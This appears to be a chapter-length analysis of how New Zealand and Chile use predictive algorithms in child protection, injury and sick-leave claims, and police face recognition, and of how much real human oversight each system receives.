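In November 2014, officials briefed the social development minister, Anne Tolley, on plans to test the model. *Governing by the Algorithm*, a teaching case by Bukowitz and O'Loughlin (2022), recounts that she was only just settling into the job and was uneasy about the idea. One proposal was to score the babies born in 2015, follow them for two years and see whether those with high scores came to the authorities' attention. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, agencies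 would have responded to reports about these children as usual.

Tolley, the minister, wrote on the papers, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She objected to identifying babies as at high risk and then doing nothing extra for them. Elspeth McLean reported in *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study* that the ministry withdrew its application to an ethics committee and that the decision became public the following July.

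The objection has some force because officials would have found it hard to explain why they had watched a child with a very high score come to harm. But it depends on the scores being good enough to act on, which the study was meant to test. Under the ministry's plan, an independent board could also have required intervention in cases of very high risk.

McLean describes the opposing views that the ministry had commissioned from two academics for the ethics committee. Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician at the University of Otago, wanted the whole project stopped. He saw little value in predicting abuse slightly better when the causes lay in poverty and its effects, and he doubted the model could match an experienced social worker who had all the relevant information. Aron Shlonsky of the University of Melbourne found the study "very compelling" and thought a model could reduce individual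 bias, but he said a risk tool was no substitute for good practice.

Their disagreement was partly about what a social worker would otherwise know. A score may add little if she has met the family and read the file, but a good deal if she has only ten minutes and a brief note from a neighbour. The cancelled study wouldn't have settled this, because social workers would not have been using the scores. But it would have compared the model's list with health boards' lists of families picked out for intensive support, which would have been useful evidence about whom each method left off.

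Vaithianathan criticised the ministry for not using the tool as intended, according to RNZ's *MSD urged to adopt predictive tool to identify at risk children*. The ministry turned to a more cautious use, in which a social worker would see a score only after someone had reported a concern. McLean reported that any live version would have no standing list of children and would instead combine a child's records when a social worker asked about that child. This avoids most of the ranking problem, because a person considers every report whatever the score.

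### A trial with invented cases

The ministry tested this idea in June 2016 at the national call centre for reports about children. Oranga Tamariki's *Report of the Enhancing Intake Decision-Making Project* says that 54 social workers each read 27 case summaries, which project staff had put together from real cases. For each summary, they decided whether to refer the child for further action and how urgently. In 12 of the cases they then saw a score on a dial, labelled low, medium or high, and could change their decision.

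The social workers changed about 15% of their decisions after seeing the score. Roughly a quarter never changed one, and 13% changed four or more. Almost all the changes were in the direction of the score, toward more urgent responses when it was high and less urgent ones when it was low. High scores had somewhat more influence, so the tool might have increased referrals overall. The social workers had disagreed about the same cases before seeing the score, and it did not reduce that disagreement.

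The other 85% of decisions weren't necessarily overrides, since a social worker who had already chosen an urgent referral had no reason to change it after seeing a high score. Social workers in the trial also had to decide before seeing the score, which gave them a chance to form their own view. Daniel sees the red 82 as soon as he opens Ruth's claim, so he might well rely on it more than they did.

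Nobody downgraded a serious case to a response more than seven days away because of a low score, which was the most encouraging result. But participants had been trained that day to refer such cases whatever the score, and they knew they were taking part in a trial. They also had shorter case histories than usual and couldn't consult colleagues. Staff might be more likely to follow a low score on a busy weekday, months after the training.

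The trial measured whether people used the score in a "safe and expected manner", so following it generally counted as success. The ministry had earlier planned to compare decisions with an expert panel's view of the best answer. That would have tested judgement better, because it could have shown whether the social workers who ignored a score were right.

Separate evidence suggested that the model might help. On past cases, it was about six percentage points more accurate than the existing decisions, which were right about 60% of the time. The ministry counted a concern as real if the agency later intervened or received another report within two years. Both outcomes depend partly on which families people are already watching. The model would also have referred more Māori children than social workers did, and the ministry didn't know why.

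The ministry released the results in October 2017 and said at the time that it had not decided whether to use such models, according to Vine's *Predictive risk modelling trialled for child protection intake decision-making* (2017).

### Chile's Child Alert System

Chile went further and put a score into use. Sebastián Piñera promised an alert system for children before he became president in 2018, and the social development ministry invited bids to design one that September. Matías Valderrama investigated the resulting system in *The Child Alert System* (2021), a study for the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, with support from the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public funder.

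Valderrama worked mainly from documents. He requested records under Chile's transparency law and read the tender files, technical reports, purchase orders and guidelines for local offices. He spoke to some officials, but key people at the ministry refused to be interviewed. His study is therefore strong on how the ministry acquired the system and how staff were supposed to use it, but it contains no observations of caseworkers at work.

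The only bid came from Adolfo Ibáñez University and the commercial arm of Auckland University of Technology, where Vaithianathan co-directed a data centre. The Chilean university had invited her to meet ministry staff before the tender, and held a seminar with her and ministry officials while it was open. The contract was worth 159 million pesos, then about US$231,000. The tender gave most of its marks for experience and method, and set no minimum ethical standard for bidders.

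The developers reviewed the ethics of their own project as part of the contract. They relied heavily on Dare's review because the two uses were so similar. Of the three foreign experts they interviewed, two worked at Vaithianathan's centre and the other worked for an American county that used a tool her team had built. The developers also interviewed experts in Chile, including two from Derechos Digitales. One of those two later helped coordinate the series that included Valderrama's study, though nothing suggests this affected his findings.

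#### What the model predicted

The two universities delivered a prototype in mid-2019. They had used records of about 3.9 million children under 16, with 280 facts about each child. These facts covered family circumstances, schooling, risks during pregnancy, earlier contact with child welfare services, and crime and poverty near the home. The records contained much more information about mothers than about fathers. Many were incomplete, so the developers replaced missing values with zero and added markers to show which sources had no data on a child.

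They tried predicting several outcomes and got the best results for separation, meaning that a child would be taken from the family within two years, which included teenagers in youth detention. They chose LASSO, a method that penalises large weights so that facts with little predictive value drop out of the formula. The 5% of children with the highest scores included between 40% and 78% of those later separated, depending on age group and model version.

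Valderrama points out that the developers did not report the rate of false alarms. In an invented example with 10,000 children, 100 of whom will be separated from their families, the best version would put 78 of those 100 among the 500 highest scores. The other 422 children with those scores would not be separated.

The local offices were supposed to reduce risks such as school dropout, drug use and abuse, which is a much broader purpose than preventing separation. Valderrama couldn't establish which outcome the ministry finally chose. If the local coordinators didn't know either, they would have struggled to judge whether a high score made sense for a particular family.

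The model was better at identifying at-risk children from poorer families than from richer ones. Poorer families have more contact with public services and so leave more records. The developers couldn't measure the difference fully, because they had no socioeconomic classification for the households of many children, including about half of those aged three or under. Removing the child welfare records would have reduced the model's reliance on past contact with the state, but it made the predictions worse for most age groups.

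The developers thought this bias was less worrying than in criminal justice because a high score led to an offer of voluntary help, which is a fair distinction. Valderrama replies that an unexpected visit about a child's safety can still feel invasive or cause conflict at home. He also worries that more visits to poor neighbourhoods would produce more alerts there, which would justify further visits. The bias can harm richer children, who miss out if the help is good, as well as poorer families, who bear most of the burden if it's unwelcome.

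The developers recommended telling front-line staff that the model was more likely to miss at-risk children in richer families. This is sensible advice, but a coordinator who receives a list of mostly poor families can't use the warning to find the children the model missed.

#### "Just another input"

A local coordinator received the ranked list and divided the cases among case managers, who each handled at least 40 at a time. A case manager tried three times within ten working days to reach a family. If the family refused or couldn't be found, the coordinator moved to the next family in the ranking. If the family agreed, the case manager visited the home, assessed the family with a standard questionnaire and wrote a plan for up to four months of support. During the visit, the case manager could add new warnings or discard existing ones.

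Staff had plenty of room for judgement once a family had agreed to take part, but less when choosing the family. The score appeared in a column beside other information, including alerts from local professionals, and coordinators and case managers could depart from the list's order. Valderrama therefore describes the score as "just another input" into human decisions, but he also notes that the list had already narrowed the choice of children.

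The score appears to have been a fairly important input. Of the children receiving support in November 2020, the predictive model had identified 56.8%. Another 32% came from alerts in an early childhood programme and 11.2% from local professionals, the other routes that Dare had recommended. These figures don't show how often a coordinator passed over a family near the top of the list.

Families saw the consent form only after the model had put them on the list. The form authorised the use of data needed for "targeting" services but did not mention a risk score, so a parent could refuse the visit without learning why the office had called.

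Twelve offices took part in the pilot, and by August 2020 they were serving 3,354 children. The ministry planned to expand to more municipalities between 2020 and 2022 and eventually to cover the whole country. Officials told Valderrama that improving the model wasn't a priority, partly because of the budget. They also said that a Spanish consultancy, Eticas, was auditing it for bias with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank, but he found no published results. When he asked how the model performed in use, officials said it was hard to release more about a tool still in its pilot phase, which is a weak reason because the pilot was already sending people to families' homes.

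### How much the assessments saw

| Assessment | Who did it, and for whom | Stage | Ties to the developers | Observed staff using the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, 2013 | Philosopher, for the ministry | Before any trial | Ethics member of the original team | No |
| Graham, 2013 | Government statistician, for the ministry | Feasibility study | None stated | No |
| Pierse and Shlonsky, 2014 | Academics, for the ministry | Before the cancelled study | None stated | No |
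| Oranga Tamariki, 2016 | The agency itself | Simulation | Developed the tool being tested | Yes, on composite cases |
| Valderrama, 2021 | Researcher, for Derechos Digitales | Live pilot | None stated | No |

Dare's ethical review deserves more caution than the official description might suggest, because he had worked on the project he was judging. *Vulnerable Children* lists him as the team's ethics member, and he and Vaithianathan both co-wrote a separate review of the ethical issues for Māori. However, his recommendations were demanding, and reviewers from outside the team examined his work.

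New Zealand's assessors generally had good access to the model but no live use to examine. Chile had live use, and Valderrama was independent of the ministry and the developers, but he couldn't get the information he needed. Only the 2016 simulation recorded what social workers did after seeing a score. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a later randomised trial in child protection, which Vaithianathan's centre supported.

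Chile's ministry may have been able to learn more without a new experiment. Its software recorded each step of a case, from the coordinator's assignment to the final follow-up. Using these records and the original rankings, officials could probably have counted how often coordinators skipped a family and checked what reasons they gave. To learn about the children who never made the list, officials would have needed to compare it with later reports from schools, clinics and the police.

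## Algorithms in injury and sick-leave claims

In child protection, a low score usually means that no caseworker visits the family. In claims work, the lack of human review can benefit the claimant, because an agency may approve claims automatically and leave only refusals to staff. Scotland's benefits service did this, and New Zealand's accident insurer and Chile's public sick-leave system divide the work the same way. Chile's social security regulator, which hears complaints about refused sick leave, also has predictive models, but it is much harder to find out what they do and whether officials use them.

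### New Zealand's accident claims

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is the state insurer for accidental injuries. *Like the NZISM, the NZAIM should delineate the different types of algorithm*, part of a proposal for government-wide AI guidance, describes how a claim passes through ACC's software. Suppose Ruth slips on a wet floor at work, hurts her back and makes a claim that includes a short description of the accident.

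First, software uses a set of rules to search Ruth's description for particular terms and turn them into coded facts. People have to keep the rules up to date, because the rules miss terms that nobody has added yet. The proposal's examples are a collision with a "Flamingo", a make of scooter, and a Tesla that hit a pole on autopilot.

If the rules succeed in coding the claim, software then compares it with past claims using a logistic regression, the same type of formula that New Zealand's social development ministry used for its child-risk score. Depending on the result, ACC either accepts the claim immediately or holds it for manual assessment. A person acts only on the held claims, and since the model has no "refuse" result, any refusal has to come from a person.

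This protects Ruth from the worst mistake the software could make. If the model misjudges her claim, an assessor can still read the description, ask her clinic for more detail and accept the claim. The assessor is also better placed than Daniel was with her rent supplement, because the software has not recommended a refusal for the assessor to click through.

### What nobody checks when software can only approve

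The most obvious gap is that wrong acceptances can go unnoticed, because no official looks at a claim that the software accepts and a claimant paid by mistake has little reason to complain. ACC can test the model on past claims that were not used to train it, and can compare the results by sex and age to check fairness. But such a test measures agreement with earlier decisions. If staff used to accept a certain kind of doubtful claim, the model will learn to accept it too and will score well for doing so.

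The problem can grow over time. Once software accepts the easy claims, staff stop deciding them, so there are no new human judgements for the model to learn from. An agency that retrained its model on the software's own acceptances would treat the software's mistakes as correct answers. Having staff assess a small random sample of the accepted claims would avoid this at a modest cost.

Delay is a less visible problem, and it depends on where the agency sets the threshold for acceptance. Let p be the estimated probability that staff would accept a claim, w the cost of accepting one they would have refused, and h the cost of a manual assessment, including the claimant's wait. Immediate acceptance has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, so it is cheaper than holding the claim when

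p > 1 − h/w

If a wrong acceptance costs $2,000 and an assessment costs $100, the threshold is 0.95. If a backlog raises the cost of each assessment to $300, the threshold falls to 0.85, and the software accepts many claims that staff would previously have seen. These figures are illustrative, and ACC may choose its threshold differently. Managers can greatly alter how many people get a human decision without changing the rule that only a person may refuse a claim.

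An agency that wanted to save money could also raise the threshold. The software would still refuse no one, but more people with valid claims would have to wait, and assessors would wrongly decline some of them. If the model held older people's claims more often, older people would be more likely to face a delay or a wrongful refusal.

An assessor may never see a score, but she knows that the software did not accept any of the held claims in her queue. She might reasonably take that as a reason for doubt, even if the only problem with Ruth's claim was an unusual description. Requiring a person to make any refusal doesn't ensure that the person starts with an open mind. ACC could test for this by adding some claims that the software would have accepted to the queue, without telling assessors which ones, and seeing how many they refused.

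The companion piece *Guidance must acknowledge different requirements across different use cases* names the tool "Probability of Accept" and credits it, without giving figures, with financial benefits for ACC and a better experience for injured people. It also notes that ACC's uses appeared in the 2018 government stocktake but not in a 2024 survey, which asked agencies for "AI use cases" without prompting them to consider older statistical techniques. As a result, a tool that decides which claimants wait for a person dropped off a public list while chatbots and transcription tools were attracting attention.

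The Official Information Act gives people a right to reasons for a decision, whether software or a person made it. This right is useful to someone whose claim an assessor has refused, but less useful while a claim is on hold, because there is no decision yet to explain.

### Chile's sick-leave network

In Chile, a worker too ill to work needs a medical leave certificate from a health professional, and the worker's insurer must approve it before paying. Most people belong to Fonasa, the public health fund. Regional medical commissions (COMPIN) review its members' certificates. Bernales, Bravo and colleagues (2020) report that about 10,000 certificates were overdue in the Santiago region alone at the start of 2018. Around 70% of Fonasa's contributors earned less than 650,000 pesos a month, then about US$800, so a late payment could leave a household short of money for basic needs.

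The government's response included a neural network, which the Santiago commission piloted in November 2018 and put into regular use the next month. It handles only electronic certificates, because paper ones lack the coded diagnosis it needs.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Person | A health professional prescribes a period of leave |
| First sort | Software | Fixed rules send complicated certificates to a medical auditor and the rest to the network |
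| Second sort | Software | The network marks each certificate "approve" or "review" |
| Approval | Software, then an institutional signature | The commission approves the first group in bulk |
| Review | Person | A medical auditor approves, refuses, shortens or extends the leave, or asks for more documents |
| Payment | Commission's payments unit | The unit calculates the benefit |

The rules in the first sort flag late certificates, duplicates for the same period, leave that seems too long for the diagnosis, illnesses that work may have caused, and workers who seem unlikely to recover enough to return to work. They would normally not flag a simple case of flu, which would then go to the network.

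The network takes in 84 facts about a certificate and passes them through three layers of 200 artificial neurons each. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before it, giving some more weight than others, and two final neurons stand for "approve" and "review". If every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, the network has about 98,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 85 for a logistic regression using the same 84 facts. Approvals don't usually need an explanation, but an auditor who receives a certificate marked "review" may well want to know what looked wrong, and that is hard to work out from a network of this kind.

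The signature in the fourth step is at most a formal review. The commission approves certificates in bulk, and Bernales and colleagues say that those the network clears can go through with no additional process, so these decisions are in effect solely automated. That is easier to accept than in the case of Ruth's refused supplement, because the worker gets the leave the doctor prescribed.

### What the speed study measured

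Bernales and colleagues compared 311,826 electronic certificates that the Santiago commission received in December of each year from 2015 to 2018. Medical auditors reviewed all the certificates from the first three years, and the new system handled those from 2018. The researchers estimated how quickly certificates left the queue, adjusting for the worker's age and sex, the diagnosis, the length of the leave and the daily balance between certificates received and processed. The 2018 rate was 5.5 times the 2015 rate, 1.8 times the 2016 rate and 1.7 times the 2017 rate.

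The last comparison is the most informative because much of the improvement came before the network. The median processing time fell from 26 days in 2015 to 15 in 2017, while the commission was making other changes such as hiring more doctors. It fell to 13 days in 2018, when the typical number of auditors at work each day also rose from nine to twelve. The adjustment for the daily balance may account for some of this, but comparing one December with the network to three without it can't fully separate the network's effect from other changes.

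The gains were also uneven. The fastest quarter of certificates took up to eight days in 2017 and up to three in 2018. The slowest quarter took at least 21 days in 2017 and at least 22 in 2018. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if software approves simple cases quickly while difficult ones still wait for a person. After adjustment, certificates that ended in something other than approval moved 1.2 times as fast as in 2017, so people with harder cases seem to have benefited too, though much less.

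Even these figures may slightly understate how long workers waited. The researchers measured the time until the commission issued a ruling, and they counted "pending" as a ruling, which applies to certificates that need further documents. A worker whose case was pending might therefore count as processed while still waiting for money. Pending cases made up 0.4% of the total in 2017 and 3.8% in 2018.

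The study reports that, in a test before the launch, the network agreed with auditors on 97.6% of the 76,728 certificates they had handled over sixteen days in the first half of June 2018. Agreement was about equally high for certificates the auditors had approved and those they had not. Nobody re-examined the other 2.4%, roughly 1,840 certificates, to see whether the network or the auditor was right. The test therefore shows how closely the network matches the auditors' decisions, but gives little evidence of whether those decisions were correct.

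The study didn't measure human review. It has no data on how long auditors spent on a certificate, what the network's "review" mark looked like on their screens or how often they approved a certificate with that mark. The share of refusals did rise from 3.0% in 2017 to 4.7% in 2018, a possible sign that something changed.

Bernales and colleagues think auditors had more time to give complicated cases proper attention. They also say the network detected patterns of possible abuse that auditors had been missing. Both explanations are plausible, and a higher refusal rate may be good if the extra refusals were correct. But mental health diagnoses, which often need more investigation, also rose from 22% to 28% of certificates. An auditor who knows that software has not approved a certificate may also be harder on it. Having a second auditor review a sample of refusals without knowing how the certificates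 had reached the queue would have helped to separate these explanations.

The assessment was not independent, because the researchers included one employee each from Fonasa, the commission and a private engineering firm, as well as two people from the University of Chile. They had unusually good access to the data, and they published the numbers on refusals and pending cases that make their results look less impressive. But no outsider seems to have repeated the work.

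In September 2025 Chile's Transparency Council (Consejo para la Transparencia) asked Fonasa for documentation of the system. Fonasa withheld part of it, arguing that revealing technical details could interfere with its supervisory work. According to the Council's *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica* (2026), Fonasa supplied a summary of how the system works and reported having no audit or results reports. The public health department that the commissions belong to told the Council it had no automated or semi-automated decision systems of its own, although the Council's request had named three other tools. So it isn't clear which agency would answer for a bulk approval that turned out to be wrong.

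### When people refuse

Reserving refusals for people helps only to the extent that they refuse the right claims. Chile has some evidence on this because workers can challenge a refusal, first with the commission or the private insurer and finally with the social security regulator, the Superintendencia de Seguridad Social (SUSESO).

SUSESO's *Guía Técnica*, a 2023 brief for companies that wanted to build software for it, gives figures for the 8.5 million sick-leave certificates processed in 2021. Insurers and commissions refused 10.5% of them at first, but only 6% remained refused after challenges, so more than four in ten of the original refusals were overturned. Private insurers, which pay for the leave they approve, refused 20.8% and lost 59.3% of the cases that workers contested. The figures for Fonasa's members were 7.8% and 32.9%.

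By 2021 the neural network had been running in Santiago for over two years, but it could not refuse sick leave, so a person had made every refusal to Fonasa members there. Across the country, about a third of the members who contested a refusal won. They may have had stronger cases than those who gave up, and some may have supplied documents that the first reviewer never saw. But a claimant who is wrongly refused still has to spend weeks or months getting the decision corrected.

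SUSESO's *Proyecto de Mejora Integral de los Procesos de Atención Ciudadana*, the plan for its modernisation project, estimated that only about 10% of people who were refused sick leave or workplace injury cover complained to the regulator. It attributed this to people not knowing they could complain or not trusting the process. Among those who complained about sick leave in 2021, 38.4% succeeded.

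### What SUSESO's models predict

Descriptions of SUSESO's software disagree about what it does. Terán Terán and Gómez Orrego write in *La IA y la protección del individuo en el procedimiento administrativo* that the regulator uses a predictive model based on clinical criteria to determine whether sick leave is justified. Other accounts describe a model that predicts who will complain. These would need very different kinds of human review, since a person should certainly check a judgement about someone's illness but could reasonably leave a forecast of complaints unchecked.

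The most likely explanation is that there were several models from the start. SUSESO hired the consultant José Munizaga-Rosas to test machine learning on its complaints process between December 2017 and April 2018. The work had four parts, according to *Consultoría de Ciencia de Datos para Procesos de Reclamos de Licencias Médicas* (Munizaga-Rosas, 2018).

| Part | What the software estimates or suggests | What a mistake could do |
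|---|---|---|
| Complaint prediction | Which people with refused leave will complain | Staff prepare a file too late, or for nothing |
| Case assignment | Which professional should handle a complaint | The case goes to someone slow or unsuitable |
| Suggested ruling | The most reasonable ruling, judging by similar past cases | An old error may shape a new decision |
| Return prediction | Who will come back after a ruling | Staff prepare for the wrong cases |

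SUSESO told Munizaga-Rosas that assembling the file caused the longest wait, so predicting who was about to complain would let it start early. He warned that accuracy could be misleading. Because so few people complained, a useless model that always predicted "no complaint" would still be right about 90% of the time.

This kind of prediction can disadvantage some people even though an official still decides each complaint. A model trained on past complaints will mostly identify people similar to those who have complained before. If SUSESO prepared those people's files early, they would get faster answers, and people from groups that rarely complain would wait longer when they did.

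The suggested ruling matters far more for the final decision. The software looks for past cases similar to the new one and proposes a ruling based on them. A professional decides, but may well have the proposal in mind while reading the file, much like Daniel looking at the word "decline". The proposal could help if it led professionals to decide similar cases alike, but it could also pass on the habits of earlier reviewers, for instance if they had been too strict about depression.

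### The university chapter and SUSESO's replies

The fullest outside examination of the complaints model is a chapter by Smart Larraín and Tabilo Morales in *El presupuesto público chileno con enfoque de derechos humanos*, published by Diego Portales University in 2025. They read tender documents and budgets, and sent SUSESO requests under the transparency law. They found no independent audit, and no public document explaining how the model weighs its variables, how SUSESO validated it or how a person reviews its results. SUSESO repeatedly referred them to the tender documents and said its measurements of transparency and bias would be available only once the project was in operation.

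That is the wrong order, as the two researchers say, because an agency should look for bias before a model affects anyone. Some problems only appear in use, as SUSESO could fairly reply, so it should test a model both before and after it goes into use.

SUSESO's heavy workload makes it tempting for staff to accept a suggested ruling. The chapter reports 117,978 complaints over rejected sick leave in 2024, and 308 staff in the whole agency in 2025. However, SUSESO explains in its 2024 statistics that its figures count case files, each of which contained an average of 2.29 complaints about sick leave. Only about 80 people process medical claims, according to Kaye (2024) in *AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum article based on interviews with SUSESO staff. That would be nearly 1,500 files a year for each of them, or roughly seven every working day, before counting other kinds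 of claim.

Smart Larraín and Tabilo Morales describe a plan to cut the average review time for sick-leave complaints from about 120 days to around 30. But in SUSESO's own project plan, 120 days was the average for complaints about workplace injury and illness cover, while complaints about ordinary sick leave took 60. The goal for both was 30 days or less. For most people with a sick-leave complaint, the goal was therefore to halve the wait, which would still help someone without wages.

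It is harder to establish whether the model was in use. SUSESO told the researchers in 2025 that its models were being trained and would be integrated later. A fact sheet from Adolfo Ibáñez University, its partner on the project, listed the model as in use on 8 May 2020. In a public presentation the same year, SUSESO officials said they had put two models into their electronic case system, one that predicted complaints and one that found similar rulings.

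These statements, which Smart Larraín and Tabilo Morales treat as contradictory, may partly refer to different software. The models in the 2020 presentation were random forests, which combine many decision trees. In 2023 SUSESO opened a tender for a new sick-leave model, and Consejo para la Transparencia reports that X-Consulting won it at a price of 55.2 million pesos. Kaye describes the new model as using gradient boosting, a different way of combining models, and reports that SUSESO expected to deploy it within months of November 2024. On this reading, an older set of models went into use in 2020 and a newer one was still in training in 2025.

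SUSESO has not clearly said whether officials still use the 2020 models, and its statement to the researchers did not mention them. When the Transparency Council asked about the complaints model in September 2025, SUSESO cited X-Consulting's final report on "implementation, integration and support" but did not attach it. That report's title suggests that the new model had moved beyond training, though the report could have been finished before any official used the software. SUSESO also refused to release a manual, and the Council's report is inconsistent about whether the manual was for the complaints model or for a separate system that manages maternity benefits.

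SUSESO's technical guide gives a more reassuring account of the human role, at least for 2023. It describes the review of complaints as manual. Staff read, transcribe and classify the documents in most cases, and experts then make a series of judgements before upholding or reversing a refusal. The lack of a published review procedure for the model therefore doesn't show that people had stopped reviewing complaints. But software could still have been predicting complaints or finding similar cases in the background, and the guide doesn't cover what a professional should do when a model suggests a ruling, or whether anyone records disagreements.

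Kaye reports that SUSESO had not yet decided whether a person or the model would approve and deny claims. Moya, who manages the agency's technology projects, told Kaye that models should support a human decision where someone's livelihood is at stake. He worried that a good score on a fairness test could strengthen the case for removing the person, and said that the government's purchasing template contained no guidance on how people and software should work together. His view is sensible, but he was one manager and did not describe a binding rule.

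SUSESO has since reported shorter response times. In the same public account, it mentions AI models as part of its future plans, so the improvement is weak evidence that the models work.

### The mental-health model and its audit

By 2024, SUSESO was definitely using another model, which helped to resolve claims that work had caused a mental illness, such as depression after harassment. These claims are difficult because the evidence often consists of conflicting accounts of what happened at work. The model used classification trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions. Kaye reports that SUSESO had arranged an audit of the model's bias and transparency through a tender in 2023, and that the audit was still under way in late 2024. A contractor was to carry it out, while GobLab, the public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, provided assessment tools and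 advice.

Moya said that SUSESO had already scored both this model and the new complaints model with GobLab's tools. The measures included two common ways to compare the shares of favourable results in two groups, a and b. These are the statistical parity difference, a − b, and the disparate impact ratio, a/b. If 48% of women's claims and 60% of men's received favourable results, the difference would be −12 percentage points and the ratio would be 0.8.

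Such a gap would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show which claims the model got wrong, since the women and men might have brought different kinds of cases. Equal shares wouldn't prove that the model was accurate either. Neither measure shows what officials do with the model's results. A model could pass on both measures while officials accepted every result without opening the file, or fail on both while officials corrected most of its mistakes.

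SUSESO does not appear to have published the audit, and it is unclear whether the contractor finished it. The Transparency Council's 2025 request named only the complaints model and the maternity benefits system, so SUSESO's answer that it had no audit reports for those two does not show whether this audit was finished. SUSESO also has not publicly explained whether the mental-health model can recommend a refusal, or what an official must read before following such a recommendation.

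## Human confirmation in New Zealand police and intelligence work

A police examiner reviewing a suggested face match must decide whether the man in the photograph is the man on the security camera. That question is more definite than whether work caused someone's depression, where a professional has to weigh conflicting accounts and may never learn whether the software's suggestion was right. New Zealand Police have a demanding procedure for checking suggested matches. Outside experts helped shape the rules, but Police mostly check staff compliance themselves.

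### From a photograph to a name

Suppose a security camera records a man robbing a petrol station and nobody recognises him. A detective asks for a face search and a supervisor approves the request. A specialist loads a still from the footage into software that measures the face and scores how closely it matches each photograph in a police database. According to New Zealand Police's *IMS Photo Manager and ABIS 2 Project Privacy Impact Assessment* (2020), administrators set a minimum score, and the specialist sees only the photographs above it, with the best match first. Lynch and Chen reported in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) that police also planned to cap the list, for example at twenty matches, to prevent speculative searches.

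According to the privacy assessment, the database held 1.85 million photographs of about 800,000 people whom police had taken into custody, plus photographs of 245,000 firearms licence holders. Searches also cover photographs of registered child sex offenders and offenders returning from overseas, but not passport or driver licence photographs.

The software produces only a list of candidates, and a person has to decide whether any of them is the robber. Amos describes the steps in *Our place in the face race*, an article for the Police Association. A trained examiner compares the two faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis, and writes a report. A second trained examiner reviews the report, and a supervisor approves it before the detective receives a name. The detective may use the name as a lead but not as evidence.

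This comes closer to substantive review than anything Daniel could offer Ruth. The examiner can compare both images and reject every candidate. Lynch and Chen describe plans for a three-year training course, including a diploma in forensic identification. The examiners also seem to have enough time: the four-person team began work in June 2025 and had run 98 searches by 19 September, or between one and two per working day. But police hope to take on less serious offences as requests increase, which may leave examiners less time for each face.

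### A fact to check, and a list that suggests the answer

A caseworker who sees that a child has a 40% risk of maltreatment can't tell whether that figure is correct by studying the family. Even if nothing happens to the child, the estimate may have been reasonable. A police examiner's conclusion, by contrast, is right or wrong when it is made, and a fingerprint may later show which. Police could therefore measure how often their examiners are right, which is much harder to do for people who review risk scores.

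The list makes the examiner's job harder in another way. The software chooses people because they resemble the robber, so the wrong candidates are all lookalikes. The robber may also not be in the database, and the list will usually contain somebody anyway. If the database covers N people and a stranger's photograph has a chance f of scoring above the minimum, the expected number of wrong candidates is

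N × f

With 800,000 people in the database and an invented false match rate, f, of 1 in 100,000, a search would produce eight wrong candidates on average. Suppose half of all robbers recorded on camera are in the database and the software finds 90% of those. Then 45% of candidate lists would include the right person, and an examiner who always picked the most similar face would be wrong at least 55% of the time. Examiners therefore need to be able to answer "none of these" routinely, without it being treated as a failure.

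The formula also shows why Lynch and Chen warned against merging databases. Adding four million people would put another 40 wrong candidates above the same minimum score. Capping the list at twenty candidates would shorten it but might remove the robber.

According to research cited by Lynch and Chen, forensic examiners match faces about as well as good software, while ordinary people do much worse. An untrained officer who glanced at the top match would therefore add little. Even a trained examiner may struggle with the same images as the software, such as a blurred still or a photograph taken fifteen years earlier. Lynch and Chen found no studies of how accurately these systems match Māori or Pasifika faces. They also heard that sisters might share both facial features and the same moko kauae, a traditional chin tattoo, which could lead to a false match.

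The order of the list may also influence the examiner. Someone who sees the software's top match first may look for reasons to agree with it. Amos does not say in the article whether examiners see the scores, or whether the second examiner knows what the first concluded. Shuffling the candidates and asking the second examiner to compare the images afresh would make the two checks more independent, but would take longer.

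The detective then has to confirm the lead with other evidence. Police staff told Lynch and Chen that they would use sources such as fingerprints or DNA, which don't depend on appearance. A photo line-up is weaker support because the software picked the suspect for his resemblance to the robber, and a witness may pick him for the same reason. According to the privacy assessment, a false match could lead to an arbitrary arrest. This has happened in Michigan, where police held a man overnight after a faulty match.

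Checking works differently in other police uses of face recognition. A specialist group uses BriefCam, a video analysis tool, to find a known person in hours of footage, and an investigator watches the clips it selects. The investigator can easily reject a clip of the wrong person but won't see what the software left out, a limitation shared by the caseworkers with their ranked lists of children.

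### The 2021 stocktake and the panel's warning

In early 2020, a small group of police staff tested Clearview AI without the necessary clearance. The tool matches faces against photographs collected from the internet. Police responded by commissioning two reviews, tightening their approval process, joining the Algorithm Charter and setting up an expert panel on new technology.

The first review was a stocktake by Taylor Fry, the consultancy that also reviewed the Charter's first year. Police asked it to list the algorithms they were using or developing and to advise on good practice. RNZ reported that Taylor Fry found about two dozen and assessed the ten riskiest. According to New Zealand Police's *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working* (2021), the consultancy judged their basic use of algorithms sound but wanted improvements in some areas. Police's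 announcement doesn't describe what access the consultants had to staff or records.

Taylor Fry recommended keeping a person in the process as best practice, according to Lynch and Chen. However, the expert panel, which reviewed the stocktake for Police, warned that "Nominal human oversight can offer false reassurance" and questioned how the consultants had rated the risk of each algorithm.

Two of the algorithms show why the warning mattered. Police had used one since 2009 to screen young offenders for risk, but nobody had assessed its predictive accuracy since 2016. An officer told to use judgement with its score would have had little idea when to distrust it. The other, still in development, would have predicted whether a motorist was likely to get into serious trouble on the road within three years. It would have helped officers decide how to deal with drivers they had stopped, according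 to RNZ's *Police drop technology designed to predict motorists* (2021). The officer would have made the final decision, but probably within minutes and with the driver waiting.

Police dropped the road algorithm, which Taylor Fry and the panel had raised concerns about. They accepted all of the panel's advice and all of Taylor Fry's recommendations except one, on a matter where the panel had given further advice. They also incorporated the panel's advice into a framework for approving new tools, according to New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology*. Mark Evans, a deputy chief executive of Police, told RNZ that nothing in the advice made him particularly concerned that algorithms had led to unfortunate or disproportionate outcomes. The panel's chair, Colin Gavaghan, hadn't seen the kind of bad outcomes reported overseas. But nobody had recently checked the accuracy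 of the youth screening tool, so the lack of known harm was fairly weak evidence that it was safe.

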